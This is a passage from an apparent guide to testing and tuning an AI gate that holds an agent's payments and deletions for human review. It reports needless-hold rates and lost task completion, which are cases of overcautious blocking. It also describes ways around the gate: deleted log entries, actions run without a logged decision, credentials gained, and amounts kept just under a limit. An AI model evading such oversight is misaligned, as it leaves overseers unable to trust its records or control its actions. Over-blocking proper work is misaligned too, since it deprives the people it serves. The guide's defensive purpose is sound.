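Most actions in a working department are proper, so even a modest rate of needless holds will delay many of them. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 proposed actions should be held. At SteerBench-Work's rates, the gate would produce the following results.

| | Held | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Should be held | 99 | 1 |
| Should run | 2,782 | 7,118 |

Only 99 of the 2,881 held actions, or about 1 in 29, would deserve to be held. Reviewing all 2,881 at six minutes each would take 288 hours. After correctly approving a hundred actions, a clerk may no longer expect to find a bad one.

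Jarmak makes the same point about automated monitoring. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless actions raises 10,000 false alarms per million of them, so a rate that looks small in a test report can fill the review queue once an agent is busy.

The gate should do better on real traffic than in the table, because most real actions are easier to judge. The models made no errors on SteerBench-Work's three plainly harmless scenarios, such as correcting a spelling mistake. Suppose that only 5% of the 9,900 proper actions are as difficult as the benchmark's, and that the gate needlessly holds 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It would then hold about 148 proper actions, and 99 of 247 holds would be justified. In Anthropic's own measurement on real coding work, 0.4% of harmless actions were blocked, which also suggests a much lower rate than 28%.

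The figure of one unsafe allow could be too optimistic, however. Half of SteerBench-Work's improper actions come from public cases that models may have read about in training, but a forged invoice from an unknown supplier would not be in their training data. If the gate missed 10% of improper actions instead of 1%, it would let ten through.

### Testing on the company's own actions

The easiest way to test the gate locally is to replay past actions whose outcomes the company knows. The gate should receive only the information available at the time. If a supplier's record already includes a fraud report filed after the payment, the test can't show whether the gate would have caught the fraud. Past approvals are unreliable labels because clerks may have approved payments they should have refused. Two people should label doubtful cases without seeing the gate's decision. If they can't agree,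 the company needs a clearer rule before it can score the gate.

A replay can't show what an agent does after a hold. In Khatchadourian's simulated bank, each hold changed the later conversation and the agent's next proposals. The agent is known to have completed its task in 81 of 270 attempts with the language-model gate, compared with 121 of 270 with simple checks of the form and of whether a policy was present. Some of the holds may have prevented harm, but the test didn't measure that.

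The next step is a trial in which clerks still decide every payment and the gate only records what it would have done. The clerks shouldn't see the gate's decisions, because they may follow them and make the gate look better than it is. The trial should cover at least one month-end, when volumes and deadlines differ.

A trial run also reveals requests that never get an answer. In Khatchadourian's test, the software put 259 of 916 proposals on hold before they reached the language model, because the requests were too large. Of the answers that came back, 98% were valid, but only 70% of all proposals got a valid answer. The company should count every proposal, including those that time out or exceed a size limit.

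Bad actions are rare, so the company also has to insert some as tests. Testers can propose a payment to an account from a forged email, a second payment of the same invoice, or a deletion in production that the request says is in staging. The money should go to an account the company controls, and the deletion should target an empty copy, so that a test action does no damage if it gets through. A tester should also try to carry out each action the gate holds through every other route the agent could use. The same cases can go to the human reviewers, who should know that tests occur but not when.

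Each test case that the gate should stop needs a matching legitimate case, such as a payment of the same amount to the same supplier, but to an account that someone has confirmed by phone. Without these matching cases, a gate that holds everything gets a perfect score. An agent can also follow the rules without completing its task. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, found that agents on business tasks with explicit prohibitions avoided the forbidden acts in 91.2% of trials but met every requirement in only 66.8%.

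The mix of test cases affects how reliably a test measures the detection rate. In an example from Jarmak, 95% of items are routine, 3% are borderline and 2% are defective. A random test set of 100 items would contain about two defects, so a single miss would change the detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests testing 40 items of each kind instead and weighting the results by each kind's real share.

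Suppose the gate holds 2 of the 40 routine items and 10 of the 40 borderline ones, and all 80 are proper. A simple average gives 15% needless holds. Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives (95 × 5% + 3 × 25%) / 98, or about 5.6%. The company should use the weighted figure to plan its reviewers' time, and each group's own rate to see where the gate is weak.

After launch, every override needs a reason from a short list, such as "supplier denied the change" or "amount corrected". The log should also include payments that the gate allowed but someone later stopped or reversed. If clerks release 395 of 400 held payments after looking up the delivery record each time, the company can attach that record to the request or write a rule that checks it.

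A log can look complete when entries are missing. Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from every record of a repeated task, and the records still matched one another perfectly. Comparing them with a second log, written as each tool finished, exposed every deletion. A finance team can do a stronger check by comparing the gate's log with the bank statement, which the bank keeps independently. Any payment on the statement without a matching decision in the gate's log has bypassed the gate.

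### How much a clean sample proves

Nobody reviews an allowed action before it runs, so someone has to check a random sample afterwards. As with the error rates in the cost formula, a sample with no harmful actions only sets an upper limit on how often they occur. At 95% confidence, that limit is about 3 divided by the number of actions sampled, so 3,000 actions with none harmful rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the rate were higher, a sample that large would contain no harmful actions less than 5% of the time.

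| Harmful actions found in 3,000 | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | About 1 in 630 |
| 2 | About 1 in 480 |

If 1 in 1,000 allowed actions is harmful, a company that allows 10,000 a month will have ten harmful ones. It may accept the $2,000 monthly loss if each costs $200, but at $50,000 each it would lose $500,000. The same sample with no harmful actions can therefore be large enough to justify allowing refunds without review, but far too small to justify doing so for large transfers.

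The calculation assumes that the checker finds every harmful action. If the checker finds only 80%, the highest plausible rate rises to about 1 in 800. The calculation also assumes a random sample, since a batch of complaints or the first 3,000 payments of the year may differ from the rest. Some harm also takes time to appear. A supplier may not report a missing payment for two months, so last week's sample can look clean only because nobody has complained yet.

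A company that samples 500 actions a month needs six months to reach 3,000. Checking them at six minutes each takes 300 hours. Each type of action needs its own sample, because thousands of correct refunds are little evidence that an agent will handle payments to new accounts correctly.

Inserted test cases have the same limitation. A gate that catches 40 of 40 bad cases could still miss about 7% of them in use. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would require it to catch 299 out of 299. Few companies can write that many realistic fraud cases, so a cap on total loss is still necessary however well the gate does in tests.

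### When to loosen a limit

A company should loosen a limit when the evidence covers the actions it wants to exempt from review. A good record on unreviewed payments up to €10,000 doesn't cover payments of €15,000, which may attract different fraud. The company can collect evidence on the larger payments by having the gate record what it would have done with them while clerks still review them.

Suppose the gate would have allowed 300 payments a month between €10,000 and €20,000, and after ten months all 3,000 have turned out to be proper. The highest plausible rate of harmful payments is then 1 in 1,000, or 0.3 a month, so the expected loss is at most €6,000 a month. Reviewing 300 payments at €20 each also costs €6,000. Since clerks miss some errors, the reviews cost more than they could be expected to save, and the company can raise the limit to €20,000.

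After three months, with about 900 payments and none harmful, the evidence would have been too weak. The rate of harmful payments could still plausibly have been 1 in 300, or one a month, with a loss of up to €20,000. The company could have raised the limit to €12,000 in the meantime, but only if it had enough payments in that range to judge.

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within each class of action, based only on evidence from that class, and keeping a permanent minimum of human approval. A year of safely restarting servers does not justify letting an agent delete volumes. The person who owns the risk should approve each step, not a manager whose targets reward faster processing.

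Cumulative caps and random sampling should stay in place after the limit changes. Fraudsters may learn of the new limit, and ten months of reviewed payments can't show how fraudsters will behave once the reviews stop.

### When to tighten it at once

Loosening needs months of evidence, but a single event can justify tightening. Restoring reviews for a week costs some time, while waiting for a statistically convincing series of losses costs the losses. The company should write the triggers in advance and let the software apply them, so that nobody has to argue for the stricter limit during an incident:

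- someone confirms a serious harmful action that the gate allowed;
- an action ran without a decision in the log, or ran although the gate held it;
- the gate misses an inserted case of a kind it previously caught;
- a source of evidence, such as the supplier register, proves wrong or comes under attack;
- the agent obtains a credential it should not have;
- the gate cannot reach its reviewer model or its records for longer than a set time.

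The stricter limit should cover the affected type of action and any others the same fault could affect. If someone has altered the supplier register, every payment that relies on it needs review, but the agent can keep drafting reports.

Each tightened limit also needs an owner and a review date. Otherwise, every incident adds a restriction that nobody removes, and the gate holds more and more actions for approval. After the investigation, the company can restore the old limit if it has removed the cause and the gate passes a new test that includes the failed case.

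### Why a model update restarts the test

A sample of 3,000 clean actions is evidence only about the system that produced them. Serdar and Mertayak warn that their scores apply to dated versions of each model and don't carry over when the provider updates it. Changing a setting can matter too, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's needless holds doubled when it was set to reason more.

The software around the model, called the harness, matters too. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-Flash had average success rates of 62.1% and 59.3% in its two harnesses, but the results differed on 134 of 570 cases. A case counted as a success if at least two of three runs succeeded. An update can therefore change many decisions without changing the average. Jarmak advises repeating the evaluation whenever the agent, the instructions for judging, the tools, the environment or the mix of cases changes.

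If only the reviewer model changes, the company can have the old and new versions judge the same 10,000 recent proposals. If the versions disagree on 60, people can examine those in a day. People should also check a sample of the cases where the versions agree, because both may make the same error. The new version can then run for a few weeks without its decisions taking effect before it replaces the old one.

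A new version of the agent itself needs more caution, because it may propose actions that the old version never did, and replaying old proposals can't reveal them. The company should return to the stricter limits for actions that could do serious harm, and begin a new sample. It should also ask the provider for a fixed model version where possible, or it may not know when the model is updated.

### Warning signs between tests

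Some problems show up in the logs before they cause a loss. Each sign below can have a harmless explanation, so someone should investigate before drawing a conclusion.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly everything | The gate holds mostly proper actions | Insert bad cases and see whether reviewers refuse them |
| Very short review times | The reviewer knows the supplier well | Compare the time with the steps the check requires |
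| Many amounts just below a limit | A supplier's standard price happens to fall there | Compare with earlier months, and add up payments by recipient |
| Repeated proposals after a hold | The agent is correcting a real mistake | See what changed between attempts |
| More changes labelled as emergencies | There were more outages | Match each one to an incident report |
| The same reason on every override | Many cases share one cause | Read a sample of the cases in full |
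| A sudden fall in holds | Someone fixed a faulty rule | Look for a model update, a new allow rule or a missing log |

Jarmak lists a short time between presentation and approval as one sign that a check may be worthwhile, but stresses that speed is not negligence. An experienced clerk may recognise a monthly rent payment in seconds, but if a first payment to a new account is approved that quickly, nobody has phoned the supplier.

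Clustering below a limit is easiest to see by comparing neighbouring ranges. Suppose a company normally receives about 40 invoices a month between €8,000 and €9,000 and about 35 between €9,000 and €10,000. If the number in the higher range rises to 90 after the review limit moves to €10,000, someone is probably splitting bills or has learned the limit. The company can start reviewing a random share of the payments just below the limit, so that staying under €10,000 no longer guarantees avoiding review.
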